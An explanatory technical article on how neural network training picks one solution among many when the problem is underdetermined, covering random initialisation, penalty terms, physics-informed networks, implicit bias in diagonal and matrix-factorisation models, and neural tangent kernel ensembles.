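# Which solution a neural network selects when its training problem is underdetermined: the roles of random initialisation and penalty terms

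## What makes a training problem underdetermined?

A training problem is underdetermined when more than one function satisfies all of its requirements. For example, the parabola y = x² passes through the data points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), but so do y = |x| and y = x⁴. At x = 2, where there is no data point, the three curves give 4, 2 and 16. Infinitely many other curves also fit, because the function x(x − 1)(x + 1) is zero at each data point, so adding any multiple of it to the parabola gives another exact fit. A curve-fitting program returns only one of these curves, and something other than the data determines which one.

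The solution set is the collection of all functions that meet the requirements. For neural networks it is usually enormous, because a network tends to have far more parameters than training examples. The function that training selects from this set determines how the network behaves on every input outside its training data.

### Networks, losses and starting points

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. A simple kind has one hidden layer of h neurons. Each neuron multiplies the input x by one weight, adds another (a bias) and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation. The output is a weighted sum:

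f(x) = a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + … + aₕσ(wₕx + bₕ) + c

Two common activations are ReLU, which is max(0, z), and tanh, which is a smooth S-shaped function. Deeper networks feed the outputs of one hidden layer into the next.

The loss measures how badly the network misses its requirements. In curve fitting it is typically the average squared gap between f(x) and the data. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves all the weights a small step downhill, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the vector of weights and η is the step size. It repeats this until the loss is low enough.

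The procedure needs a starting point, the initialisation. Practitioners draw it at random, because hidden neurons that start as exact copies receive the same updates and stay copies. Two rules set the usual size of the draw:

- The Glorot rule gives each weight mean zero and variance 2/(n_in + n_out), where n_in and n_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs of its layer.
- The He rule, designed for ReLU, uses variance 2/n_in.

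A random seed fixes the random draw of the starting weights, so reusing the seed reproduces them. A penalty term adds to the loss an amount that depends on some property of the solution other than its fit. The most familiar one is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets how strongly large weights are penalised.

### Different weights and different functions

Many weight settings can reach zero loss, and some of them compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden neurons together with all their weights only reorders the terms in the sum above. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey such symmetries in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged. In a tanh network, so does flipping the signs of both. In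 attention layers, the core of the transformers behind language models, a matching change to one weight matrix can cancel an invertible change to another. Swaps alone give a network with hidden layers of n₁, …, n_L neurons at least n₁! × … × n_L! equivalent relabellings, according to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026). For four layers of 128 neurons, that is about 10⁸⁶².

None of this affects behaviour, since relabelled networks give the same answer to every input. Two networks behave differently only when they compute different functions, such as x² and x⁴.

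If a network has D weights and fits n data points exactly, the weight settings that fit the data form a surface of dimension D − n, provided the gradients of the n outputs with respect to the weights are linearly independent on that surface (*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, 2021). *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) gives a version for smooth activations and squared loss. If each data point has b output numbers, the dimension is D − bn, though the data may first need an arbitrarily small change.

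A network with one input, one output and a hidden layer of 100 neurons has 301 weights, including biases, so fitting three data points leaves 298 dimensions of solutions. With ReLU, 100 of these dimensions, one per neuron, only rescale the weights and leave the network's curve unchanged. Moving along the other 198 generally changes the curve. With tanh, the weights can't be continuously rescaled in this way, and only swapping neurons or flipping signs preserves the curve, so the curve changes along all 298 dimensions. Redundancy among the weights therefore doesn't explain most of the freedom in either case.

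Extra neurons also change the shape of the solution set. Suppose a network is just large enough to reach zero loss, and its solution is unique except for swapping neurons within a layer. Its minima are then isolated points. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) shows that adding one neuron per layer is enough to join them into a single connected surface of zero loss.

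### Equations checked at finitely many points

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) is trained to satisfy a given equation, usually a differential equation, rather than to fit a table of correct answers. The training program picks finitely many collocation points, computes the derivatives of the network's output there, and measures the residual, which is the amount by which the output fails to satisfy the equation. The loss is the average squared residual at those points, plus similar averages for the boundary and initial conditions.

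Such an equation often has exactly one solution, which would seem to leave nothing to select. Langer (2026), in *The Ill-Posed Foundations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Their Finite-Difference Variants*, gives a very small example of why the training problem is underdetermined anyway. The equation is u′(z) = a with u(0) = u₀, and its only solution is the straight line az + u₀. Let a be positive and u₀ not negative, and consider two ReLU neurons:

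u(z) = σ(w₁z + u₀) + σ(w₂z − b), with w₁ and w₂ positive and w₁ + w₂ = a

Let z₁ be the first collocation point. For any b between 0 and w₂z₁, the second neuron is off at z = 0 and on at every collocation point. The starting value and the slope at every collocation point are correct, so the loss is zero, but the output is too low by b from z₁ onwards. The error comes from a kink between 0 and z₁, where there are no collocation points.

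In this family the error stays below a·z₁, so a collocation point nearer to zero would lower that bound. The bound does not apply to wider networks, because they can place a kink in every gap between collocation points and make it as steep as they need. Without a hidden layer the network is just wz + b, and the problem has a single solution again. Neither a finite set of checks nor a flexible network is enough on its own to make the problem underdetermined.

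In May 2026 a second paper reduced the mechanism to a few lines. Langer (2026), in *Non-Uniqueness of Solutions in Neural Variational Methods*, considers any loss that depends on a function u only through a finite list of linear measurements M(u), such as values and derivatives at chosen points. Suppose the available networks include a nonzero function Φ for which every measurement is zero. Then for any number λ,

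M(u + λΦ) = M(u) + λM(Φ) = M(u),

and the loss cannot tell u + λΦ from u. If u is a minimiser, so is every u + λΦ. The function Φ does the job that x(x − 1)(x + 1) did for the three data points. The distance from u + λΦ to the true solution is at least |λ| times the size of Φ, minus a fixed amount, so it grows without limit as λ does. Some minimisers are therefore arbitrarily far from the truth.

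The harder part of the proof is to show that a suitable Φ exists. Langer does so under these conditions:

- ReLU networks need enough depth. One hidden layer suffices for one input variable, and two hidden layers for two or three.
- A smooth activation needs sufficiently many derivatives and some point at which none of them is zero. With more than one hidden layer it must also be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing.
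- The width must be free to grow, so that the sum of two networks is again a network in the class. Each network in the resulting family still has finite width.

Langer had already proved non-uniqueness for ordinary PINNs in January, under similar conditions and for nonlinear equations as well. The same paper shows that when the equation has a solution, a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer and a suitable smooth activation reaches a loss of exactly zero. Together, the two results imply that infinitely many networks have zero loss.

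The May paper extends the argument to methods that do not measure the error in the equation at each point. The Deep Ritz method, for example, minimises an energy. For u″ = 0 with fixed values at both ends, the true solution is a straight line and the energy is the average of ½(u′)². A staircase that is level around each collocation point, with steps at any height, has zero slope wherever the program evaluates it. Its computed energy is therefore zero, lower than that of any sloping line, so the true solution is not among the minimisers.

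Weak PINNs use integrals to check the equation against n test functions. Any n + 1 linearly independent network functions have a nonzero linear combination that none of the n tests detects, even when the integrals are exact.

A training problem can remain underdetermined even with a smoothing penalty. Langer also considers problems that combine a fit to data with a penalty on derivatives. If the program evaluates that penalty only at the data points, some networks fit every point and have zero derivative at each of them. The fitting error and the penalty are then both zero, and the penalty does no smoothing. By Langer's formula, for 100 points on a line and a penalty on first derivatives, 401 hidden neurons with 1,204 weights are enough for infinitely many such solutions.

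These theorems establish which solutions exist, but not which one training finds. They also do not cover a penalty on the weights themselves, and Langer leaves open whether such a penalty restores uniqueness. In a network of fixed size, the penalty does at least exclude functions arbitrarily far from the truth, because it grows with the weights and so keeps the weights of the minimisers bounded.

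There is evidence that trained networks do violate the equation between the points where training enforces it. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, used 800 points to train a tanh network with about 50,000 weights on the convection equation, which carries a sine wave along at constant speed. When the speed was high, the network returned zero over most of the domain, a trivial solution that satisfies the differential equation but does not contain the wave. Where the network violated the equation badly, the error was smaller at the collocation points than between them. The training loss fell while the loss on a much larger set of fresh points stayed high. A penalty on the squared weights removed the failure.

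Earlier explanations had blamed poor local minima or rounding error. Andersen and Matsubara challenge the rounding-error explanation by showing that a high-precision network fails on the wave equation with 144 interior points, although earlier work had reported success with 10,201. However, they do not attribute every bad result to gaps. On the Allen–Cahn equation, whose solutions develop sharp interfaces, the losses on training and fresh points moved together, and higher precision helped.

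### Flat solutions and flat minima

The word "flat" has two unrelated uses in this subject. A flat solution is a trivial function, either a constant or, in geometry, a metric without curvature. A flat minimum is a region of weight space in which the loss stays low when the weights change a little.

A training problem can have a constant solution without its loss being flat in the output bias c, and vice versa. If every data point has the value 5, the constant function 5 fits, but any change to c raises the loss. If the problem is instead the equation u″ = −sin x between 0 and π, with only the slopes at the two ends prescribed as 1 and −1, every function sin x + c is a solution and none is constant. Changing the output bias moves the network from one solution to another while the loss stays at zero, so a continuous family of solutions is a flat set of minima.

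*Mitigating Gradient Pathology in PINNs through Aligned Constraint* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) states as a theorem that if the equation alone does not determine one solution, the functions that satisfy it form a flat, connected set, which in a large network becomes a connected valley of weight settings. The paper compares converged solutions that differ by an added constant. At each one, the largest curvature of the loss in weight space was more than 10²² times the smallest. The flat directions at different solutions coincided completely in function space but overlapped by only about half in weight space, where the valley twists.

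The theorem seems too general as stated. The equation (u′)² = 1 has the smooth solutions x + c and −x + c, which form two separate valleys with no smooth solution in between. Luo and colleagues also contrast their valleys with ordinary regression, where they say the objective has a single optimum. That is true when the target is known everywhere, but with data only at x = −1, 0 and 1, adding any multiple of x(x − 1)(x + 1) to a solution gives another solution, so the solutions form the same kind of valley. A flat minimum may therefore come from redundant weights, missing conditions or gaps between the checked points, and we cannot tell which from flatness alone.

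### What can break the tie

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example with two weights and one requirement, x₁ + 2x₂ = 1. Every point on that line has zero loss. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1/5, 2/5), the nearest point on the line. If each weight is instead written as the square of another number, training those numbers from tiny positive values ends close to (0, 1/2), with the first weight almost unused. The data and the loss are the same in both cases.

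Which solution training reaches depends on the starting weights and on the architecture, meaning how the weights enter the function. It can also depend on the step size, the optimiser and the order in which examples arrive. Researchers call a preference from any of these sources an implicit bias, because no term in the loss expresses it. Penalty terms add an explicit preference to the loss, and the term inductive bias covers both kinds. A penalty can separate solutions that fit the data equally well only if it takes different values on them, so a derivative penalty evaluated only at the data points can fail to separate them.

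## Which solution does gradient descent reach from a given start?

For a model that is linear in its weights, gradient descent reaches the solution nearest to its starting point. Let the model's output be w·x, let the rows of the matrix A be the training inputs, and let the vector y hold the targets. The loss is L(w) = ½‖Aw − y‖², and its gradient, Aᵀ(Aw − y), is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so each step changes the weights by a combination of those inputs. The component of the starting weights perpendicular to all the training inputs therefore never changes.

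Suppose training starts at w₀ and ends at w∞ with zero loss, and let v be any other solution. Then A(v − w∞) = 0, so v − w∞ is at right angles to every training input. The total movement w∞ − w₀ is a combination of those inputs, so the two differences are perpendicular and Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖v − w₀‖² = ‖v − w∞‖² + ‖w∞ − w₀‖².

If gradient descent converges to zero loss, it reaches the solution closest to its starting point w₀. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) proves this for step sizes that may change during training. The argument also covers training on small random batches, because each batch's gradient is still a combination of training inputs.

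Zhao's two-weight example illustrates this, here with a target of 5 instead of 1. The only training input is (1, 2), so the solutions are the points on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. With a step size of 0.1, each step halves the error. From (0, 0), the weights go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), and converge to (1, 2), the minimum-norm solution. From (3, 0), the output starts at 3 and must rise by 2. Training achieves this by adding 0.4 times the input to the weights, which converge to (3.4, 0.8).

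The data say nothing about movement along (2, −1), and gradient descent never moves in that direction. If the starting weights are independent normal draws with mean zero and variance s², training therefore ends at

(1, 2) + s·g·(2, −1)/√5,

where g is a standard normal number. This solution ensemble has its centre at (1, 2) and spreads only along the line of solutions. All its members give 5 on the training input. On the input (1, 0) their average output is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.89s, and on (2, −1) the standard deviation is 2.24s. Longer training does not shrink this spread, but smaller starting weights do. With D weights and n linearly independent training inputs, the average squared distance from the minimum-norm solution is s²(D − n).

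### Squared weights favour sparse solutions

The nearest-solution rule depends on how the weights enter the function. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) analyses a linear model in which each weight is a difference of two squares, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². This is a simple diagonal linear network, in which each input has its own separate path to the output. The model can still compute every linear function of its inputs, but training adjusts u and v instead of w. All the entries of u and v start at the same value a, so every wᵢ starts at zero.

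The analysis uses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to wᵢ. By the chain rule, uᵢ changes at the rate −2uᵢgᵢ and vᵢ at the rate +2vᵢgᵢ. Each entry grows or shrinks in proportion to its current size, so uᵢ is a times an exponential and vᵢ is a divided by the same exponential. For a single training input x, subtracting the squares gives

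wᵢ = 2a² sinh(λxᵢ),

where λ is one number that depends on the accumulated error. In the two-weight example this means w₁ = 2a² sinh λ and w₂ = 2a² sinh 2λ, and the condition w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fixes λ.

The same endpoint minimises a potential, a function that ranks the solutions. Woodworth and colleagues derive it as

Q(w) = a² Σ q(wᵢ/a²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

The slope of q is arcsinh(z/2). At the minimum of Q on the solution set, the gradient of Q must be a linear combination of the training inputs. For one input, this means arcsinh(wᵢ/2a²) = λxᵢ, and solving for wᵢ gives the sinh formula again. The result holds for any number of training inputs, as long as training reaches zero loss.

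If a is large, Q is close to Σwᵢ²/(4a²), so training picks the minimum-norm solution (1, 2). If a is very small, Q is close to a constant times Σ|wᵢ|, the sum of absolute values, which mathematicians call the ℓ₁ norm. Its minimiser on the line is (0, 2.5), a sparse solution, meaning one in which some weights are zero. The formula gives these endpoints:

| Starting value a | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
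| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.155 | 2.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.49 |

The sparsity comes from multiplicative growth. The second component of the input is twice the first, so the factor by which u₂ grows is the square of the factor for u₁. Starting from a = 0.01, u₂ has to grow about 158-fold to fit the data, and in that time u₁ grows only 12.6-fold. Starting from a = 10, both factors are close to 1, so squaring makes little difference.

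The closer the growth rates of the two weights, the smaller a must be. If the training input is (1.9, 2), the sparse solution is still (0, 2.5), but w₁ and w₂ grow at almost the same rate. Starting from a = 0.01, training ends near (0.97, 1.58). To bring w₁ down to 0.016, a would have to be about 2 × 10⁻²². Woodworth and colleagues prove more generally that a moderately large start is enough to come close to the minimum-norm solution, but some problems need an exponentially small one to come close to the ℓ₁ solution.

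Greater depth removes most of this difficulty. When cubes replace squares, so that wᵢ = uᵢ³ − vᵢ³, their formula gives w₁ = 0.016 at a ≈ 0.015. The two limits are the same at every depth, but the transition between them becomes faster as depth increases. An explicit penalty on the squared entries of u and v would behave differently, because the measure of size it penalises changes with depth.

Training reaches the nearest solution in terms of u and v in both limits, but not in between. In the (1.9, 2) example, the nearest solution has w₁ = 0.016 when a is about 0.007, whereas training requires an a some twenty orders of magnitude smaller to reach the same w₁.

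### Kernel and rich regimes

The two ends of the table illustrate two regimes of training. When a = 10, fitting the data moves u₂ from 10 to 10.05 and v₂ from 10 to 9.95. The output is almost exactly linear in such small changes, so the nearest-solution rule applies to u and v themselves. Researchers call this the kernel regime, or lazy training, because the neural tangent kernel hardly changes. This kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. When a = 0.01, the entries grow to many times their initial size and the kernel changes with them. This is the rich regime, which some authors call feature learning.

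Random differences in the relative sizes of the starting entries change the solution in the kernel regime but have almost no effect deep in the rich regime. Suppose the starting entries are a·cᵢ instead of a, with uᵢ and vᵢ still equal. In the large-a limit, training minimises Σwᵢ²/cᵢ², so doubling the entries that belong to w₁ moves the endpoint from (1, 2) to (2.5, 1.25). In the small-a limit, the relative sizes no longer matter, and the endpoint is (0, 2.5) with or without the doubling.

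Neither regime is better on every problem. Woodworth and colleagues considered targets that depend on only r of d inputs, plus a little noise. To predict new data well, the ℓ₁ solution needs a number of examples proportional to r·log d, while the minimum-norm solution needs a number proportional to d. However, training from a small start is slower, because the gradient vanishes at zero and leaving its neighbourhood takes longer the closer training begins. Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest start from which the trained model still predicts well. In their experiments with deep ReLU networks, the standard initialisations lay at the edge of the kernel regime.

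### Step size as a change of start

In the plain linear model, the step size affects how fast training converges but not which solution it reaches. When the weights are products of parameters, the step size also affects the solution. If wᵢ = uᵢ² in the original example, with u₁ and u₂ both starting at 0.01, gradient flow ends at w of about (0.016, 2.492), whereas gradient descent with step size 0.02 ends at about (0.023, 2.488).

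The difference arises because gradient flow compounds growth continuously, while a finite step applies it all at once. In an early step, u₁ grows by a factor of 1.2 and u₂ by 1.4. Under gradient flow, if u₁ grew by 1.2, u₂ would grow by the square of that, 1.44. The shortfall accumulates, so u₂ gains less of an advantage over u₁ and the solution is slightly less sparse.

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut show that, in diagonal networks of any depth, such errors act like a change of initialisation. Gradient descent ends exactly where gradient flow would end from a shifted start, and the bound on the shift is proportional to the largest step size. In the example, gradient flow from 0.0078 and 0.0041 reaches the same endpoint as gradient descent from 0.01 and 0.01. The shift depends on the whole course of training, so we can use the formula to explain the endpoint after training, but not to predict it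 from the starting weights alone.

Random batches have the same kind of effect, with a shift that depends on which batches were drawn. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut analyse this case only for models whose weights stay positive. Their convergence proof requires small steps, but in their experiments with 100 weights, 20 measurements and three nonzero true weights, training converged at larger steps than the proof allows. The shift grew linearly with the step size, as the theorem predicts.

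### Layers that start at different sizes

Other properties of the start matter besides its overall scale. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) study a linear network with a single hidden neuron, f(x) = p(w·x), where w holds the first-layer weights and p is the output weight. The function depends only on the product β = pw, so a large p with a small w can compute the same function as a small p with a large w.

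Under gradient flow with equal learning rates, p² and ‖w‖² change by the same amount, so the layer imbalance δ = p² − ‖w‖² keeps its starting value. If p is much larger than w, the first layer does nearly all the learning, and β can move in whatever direction fits the data, as in ordinary linear regression. If w is much larger than p, the output weight learns first, and it can only rescale β along its current direction.

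For the line β₁ + 2β₂ = 5, their formula gives three different endpoints from the same initial function, β = (3, 0):

- (3.4, 0.8) when δ is very large and positive, the nearest solution
- (3.68, 0.66) when the layers are balanced, with δ = 0
- (5, 0) when δ is very large and negative, which keeps the starting direction exactly.

Two networks that compute the same function before training can therefore learn different functions from the same example. If the initial function shrinks towards zero, the first two cases both lead to the minimum-norm solution (1, 2), but the last keeps its starting direction.

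The balanced network is in the rich regime, since its kernel changes during training, but from small initial weights it reaches the same solution as lazy training, (1, 2). Rich training therefore does not always produce sparse solutions. The diagonal network's solutions were sparse because each input had its own path, whereas all the inputs to the balanced network share one neuron.

Kunin and colleagues find that fast rich learning needs balanced layers in linear networks of this kind, but that a dominant output layer can speed it up in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The first-layer weights then change direction quickly, which changes the inputs each neuron responds to, even though the weights move only a short distance. With a dominant first layer, the neurons keep their initial directions and training mostly rescales them. When Kunin and colleagues trained wide ReLU networks on data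 generated by a narrow one, test loss was lowest with a small overall initial scale and a dominant output layer. In a two-dimensional version, the neurons lined up with those of the generating network.

### A ReLU unit may never see an example

With ReLU, the initial weights can determine whether an example affects training at all. A single unit computes max(0, w·x). When w·x is negative, the output and gradient are both zero, so the example does not change the weights.

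In the running example, a ReLU unit that starts at (3, 0) has w·x = 3 and trains to (3.4, 0.8), as the linear model does. A unit that starts at (−3, 0) has w·x = −3, so it outputs 0 instead of the target 5, receives no gradient and stays at (−3, 0). If the starting distribution is symmetric about zero, half of the draws get stuck this way.

With many examples, the set of active ones can change during training. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that once this set stops changing, the unit behaves as a linear model trained on the active examples alone. With a small enough step size, it then converges to the solution nearest to the weights it had at that point. The nearest-solution rule therefore still holds, but only for a subset of the data that depends on the start.

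Lai and colleagues then ask when that subset is the right one. They assume random inputs with many more dimensions than examples, which makes the inputs nearly perpendicular, and small initial weights at which every example is active. With high probability, the unit fits every positive target and outputs zero for every negative one, which is the best possible fit because its output cannot be negative. If the inputs have equal variance in all d dimensions and n₋ targets are negative, the solution it reaches is at a distance of order √(n₋/d) from the minimum-norm solution. If all the targets are positive, it reaches exactly the minimum-norm solution.

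This result depends heavily on the assumption that every example starts active. In the paper's simulations with ordinary random starts, an example with a positive target stayed inactive if it started inactive, and training ended at a poor local minimum. Nearly perpendicular inputs make this worse, because fitting one example barely changes w·x for another and so cannot activate it. Having many neurons helps, since each example then has a good chance of activating at least one.

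For data without such structure, Lai and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Vardi and Shamir that no general rule of this type covers a single ReLU unit on all datasets, even if training is assumed to reach zero loss. However, the endpoint is at most twice as far from the start as the nearest solution is.

### Classification and the maximum margin

In the examples so far, the targets are numbers, and the weights stop changing once the outputs match them. Classification, by contrast, usually uses the logistic loss, which is log(1 + exp(−y·w·x)) for an example x with label y of +1 or −1. This loss falls as y·w·x grows but never reaches zero. If a linear rule separates the two classes, gradient descent therefore keeps enlarging the weights forever, and only their direction converges.

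According to Lai and colleagues, Soudry and colleagues and Ji and Telgarsky identified that direction in separate 2018 papers as the maximum-margin solution, the separating boundary that lies as far as possible from the closest training example. Equivalently, it is the direction of the smallest w for which y·w·x is at least 1 on every example.

The limit is the same from every starting point. As in regression, the part of the starting point at right angles to the data never changes, but its share of w shrinks to zero as the rest of w grows.

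The start does not affect the limiting direction, but its influence shrinks extremely slowly. Suppose the only training example is (1, 2) with label +1, so that the maximum-margin direction has w₂/w₁ = 2. From (3, 0), training moves the weights to (3 + t, 2t), and t grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps, because the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. With a step size of 1, the ratio w₂/w₁ reaches 1 after about 13 million steps, and reaching 1.9 would take around 10¹²⁴. The start can therefore still matter a great deal when training actually stops.

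### Matrix factorisation and the limits of norms

In each case above with a clean answer, training minimises some measure of size or distance. Whether all implicit bias works this way became a central question in the study of matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix from a few known entries. The problem is underdetermined because the missing entries could be anything.

Writing the unknown matrix as a product, W = W₂W₁, and training both factors amounts to training a linear network with one hidden layer. More factors make the network deeper. In practice, gradient descent from a small start tends to find matrices of low rank, whose rows are all combinations of a few patterns. In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that this happens because small starts and small steps lead to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values,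 which are the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes.

This is the matrix version of the ℓ₁ result, and Woodworth and colleagues prove something close to it in one setting. If the measurement matrices commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter, the potential Q applies to the spectrum of W. In that case ½σ√k takes the place of a², where k is the inner dimension of the product and σ is the typical size of the product's entries at the start. Width therefore matters as well as scale, and a very wide factorisation can be in the kernel regime even though its initial output is close to zero. Measurements of single entries do not commute, but Woodworth and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on low-rank matrices.

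Deeper factorisations cast doubt on the nuclear norm conjecture. They recover low-rank matrices more accurately, which suggests a stronger bias. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) showed that the main theoretical evidence for the conjecture, a proof for a restricted setting, extends to any depth. If the same norm is minimised at every depth, it cannot by itself explain the improvement. The paper suggested that no simple norm could explain it, and that an explanation would have to follow the path of training. The improvement might have a less drastic explanation, since in the diagonal networks depth leaves the limit unchanged and only brings training closer to it from a realistic start.

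*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) uses a 2-by-2 matrix to show that minimising a norm and getting close to low rank can require different solutions. The two off-diagonal entries are 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry z is missing, so any value of z gives a solution. The usual matrix norms, including the nuclear norm, are smallest at z = 0, and minimising any norm keeps z within a bounded range. Every solution has rank 2, but the product of the two singular values is always 1, so a large z makes one of them tiny and brings the matrix close to rank 1. Both singular values are 1 at z = 0, and they are about 10.1 and 0.1 at z = 10.

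Every solution has determinant z·0 − 1·1 = −1. Under gradient flow, if the factors start balanced (the matrix form of δ = 0), the determinant of their product never changes sign. A run that starts with a positive determinant therefore cannot reach a solution. Its loss can still approach zero, but only if z goes to infinity. For example, when the off-diagonal entries are close to 1 and the bottom-right entry has fallen to 0.01, z must be about 100 or more to keep the determinant positive.

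For common random initialisations, the determinant starts positive with probability one half, and scaling down the initial values does not change its sign. When it starts positive, every norm of the matrix grows without bound as the loss goes to zero, while the matrix approaches rank 1. Razin and Cohen prove that the loss reaches zero for two factors started at a multiple of the identity matrix, and they observed the norms diverge in experiments at several depths.

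The conclusion also holds if the known corner entry is a small number ε instead of zero. Runs with the matching sign of determinant then end with z at roughly 1/ε or beyond, which is finite but can exceed the minimum-norm value by any amount if ε is small enough. Some experiments can't distinguish a preference for a small nuclear norm from a preference for low rank. When the true matrix has low rank and enough of its entries are known, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm is typically the low-rank one, so both explanations predict the same answer.

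Razin and Cohen propose that the bias is towards low rank. They support this with experiments on tensors (arrays with more than two indices), whose factorisations correspond to a type of nonlinear network. Gradient descent from small initial values again tended to find low-rank solutions. These experiments are evidence of a tendency but don't prove which solution training selects. Razin and Cohen's result also doesn't cover the half of the runs that start with a negative determinant.

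Norm-like descriptions remain correct in narrower settings. Kunin and colleagues found in 2024 that in two-layer linear networks with a particular matched start, a potential governs the singular values, changing from their sum in the rich regime to the sum of their squares in the lazy regime. In that setting each training input comes with all of its outputs, whereas matrix completion reveals isolated entries, which allows z to grow to infinity.

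## What does a random starting function leave in the trained network?

A network with random weights computes some function before training begins. Training corrects this function at the training points, but part of it can remain elsewhere. For very wide networks that fit numerical targets, the remaining part has an exact formula, which follows from the nearest-solution rule for linear models.

### The neural tangent kernel

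Suppose gradient descent takes a small step on one training example x′, where the output is too high by e. The step changes the weights by −ηe∇f(x′), where ∇f(x′) lists the slopes of the output at x′ with respect to all the weights. The output at another input x then changes by about −ηe·K(x, x′), where

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

K(x, x′) is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). For the straight line f(x) = b + wx, the slopes with respect to b and w are 1 and x, so K(x, x′) = 1 + xx′. A gradient step on an example at x′ = 1 moves the output at x = 3 twice as far as the output at x = 1, and leaves the output at x = −1 unchanged.

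In most networks the slopes depend on the current weights, so the kernel varies from seed to seed and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that both effects disappear as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. The kernel then depends only on the depth, the activation and the variance of the initial weights. Each neuron's response hardly changes, because small changes across many neurons add up to the whole correction.

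Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that such a network trains like its linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f(x, θ) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)·(θ − θ₀).

The gradients ∇f₀(xᵢ) now take the place of the training inputs in the nearest-solution rule. The total weight change is a combination of them, Σcᵢ∇f₀(xᵢ), and it adds ΣcᵢK(x, xᵢ) to the output. Let X be the list of training inputs and y the list of targets. Fitting the data requires K(X, X)c = y − f₀(X), and solving for c gives

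f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X)·K(X, X)⁻¹·(y − f₀(X)).

The trained function is the starting function plus a correction. Many corrections fit the data, and training selects the one with the smallest kernel norm. The kernel norm of a function is the length of the shortest weight change that produces it in the linear approximation.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, proved that training ends at the same function for a broad class of regression losses. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 neurons on four points of the curve sin 4x, twice from the same starting weights, once with the squared error as the loss and once with the fourth power of the error. The two trained curves overlapped at the test points as well as the training points.

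### One data point and two starts

Take the straight-line model again, with a single data point, y = 2 at x = 1. Here K(x, 1) = 1 + x and K(1, 1) = 2, so the formula becomes

f(x) = f₀(x) + (1 + x)·(2 − f₀(1))/2.

| Starting function | Shortfall at x = 1 | Trained function | Value at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 + x | 4 |
| 0.6x | 1.4 | 0.7 + 1.3x | 4.6 |
| −0.6x | 2.6 | 1.3 + 0.7x | 3.4 |

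All three lines fit the data point, and the mean of the last two is 1 + x, the line obtained by starting from zero. For any starting slope s, the trained line is 1 + x + (s/2)(x − 1), where the last term is what remains of the starting function.

Rearranging the general formula separates the same two parts:

f(x) = K(x, X)·K(X, X)⁻¹·y + [f₀(x) − K(x, X)·K(X, X)⁻¹·f₀(X)].

The first part is the answer from a zero start. The bracket is the leftover, which is the starting function minus the function that a zero-start network would learn if it were trained on the starting function's values at the training points. The leftover is zero at every training point. It does not depend on the targets, so for a given seed and set of inputs it is the same whether the targets are accurate or pure noise.

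### The mean and spread of an ensemble

Over many seeds, the starting functions of a very wide network average to zero. The trained networks therefore average to the solution that training would reach from a zero starting function, and their spread is the typical size of what remains of the starting function after training. Widening the network does not reduce this spread, because with standard scaling the starting function stays about the same size. Jacot and colleagues trained ten networks at each of two widths, 50 and 1,000, on four points of a circle. At both widths, the mean and spread were close to the infinite-width prediction.

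The spread is not generally a Bayesian measure of uncertainty. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over functions, and conditions it on the data to obtain a posterior. A wide network's random starting function is a draw from such a prior, a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. However, Lee and colleagues showed that training all the layers does not, in general, turn these draws into samples from the posterior of any probabilistic model.

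The mismatch arises because the starting functions have covariance C(x, x′), whereas the correction uses the tangent kernel K, which equals C plus a contribution from the layers before the last. If only the last layer is trained, K equals C and the ensemble does sample the posterior.

In the straight-line example, if the starting slope s is standard normal and the starting intercept is zero, then C = xx′, while K = 1 + xx′. Among the starting functions sx, only 2x passes through the data point, so the posterior is 2x with no uncertainty. The trained ensemble instead has mean 1 + x and variance (x − 1)²/4. A prior with covariance 1 + xx′ would give the same mean but twice the variance, (x − 1)²/2.

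In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) supply the missing variance by adding to each network a random function that stays fixed during training. In the example, this function would be a random constant r with variance 1. The leftover becomes (s − r)(x − 1)/2, whose variance is (x − 1)²/2, matching the posterior. For deep networks, they build the extra function from a second random draw of the weights. They prove that, in the wide limit, the resulting ensemble makes more conservative predictions than a standard one.

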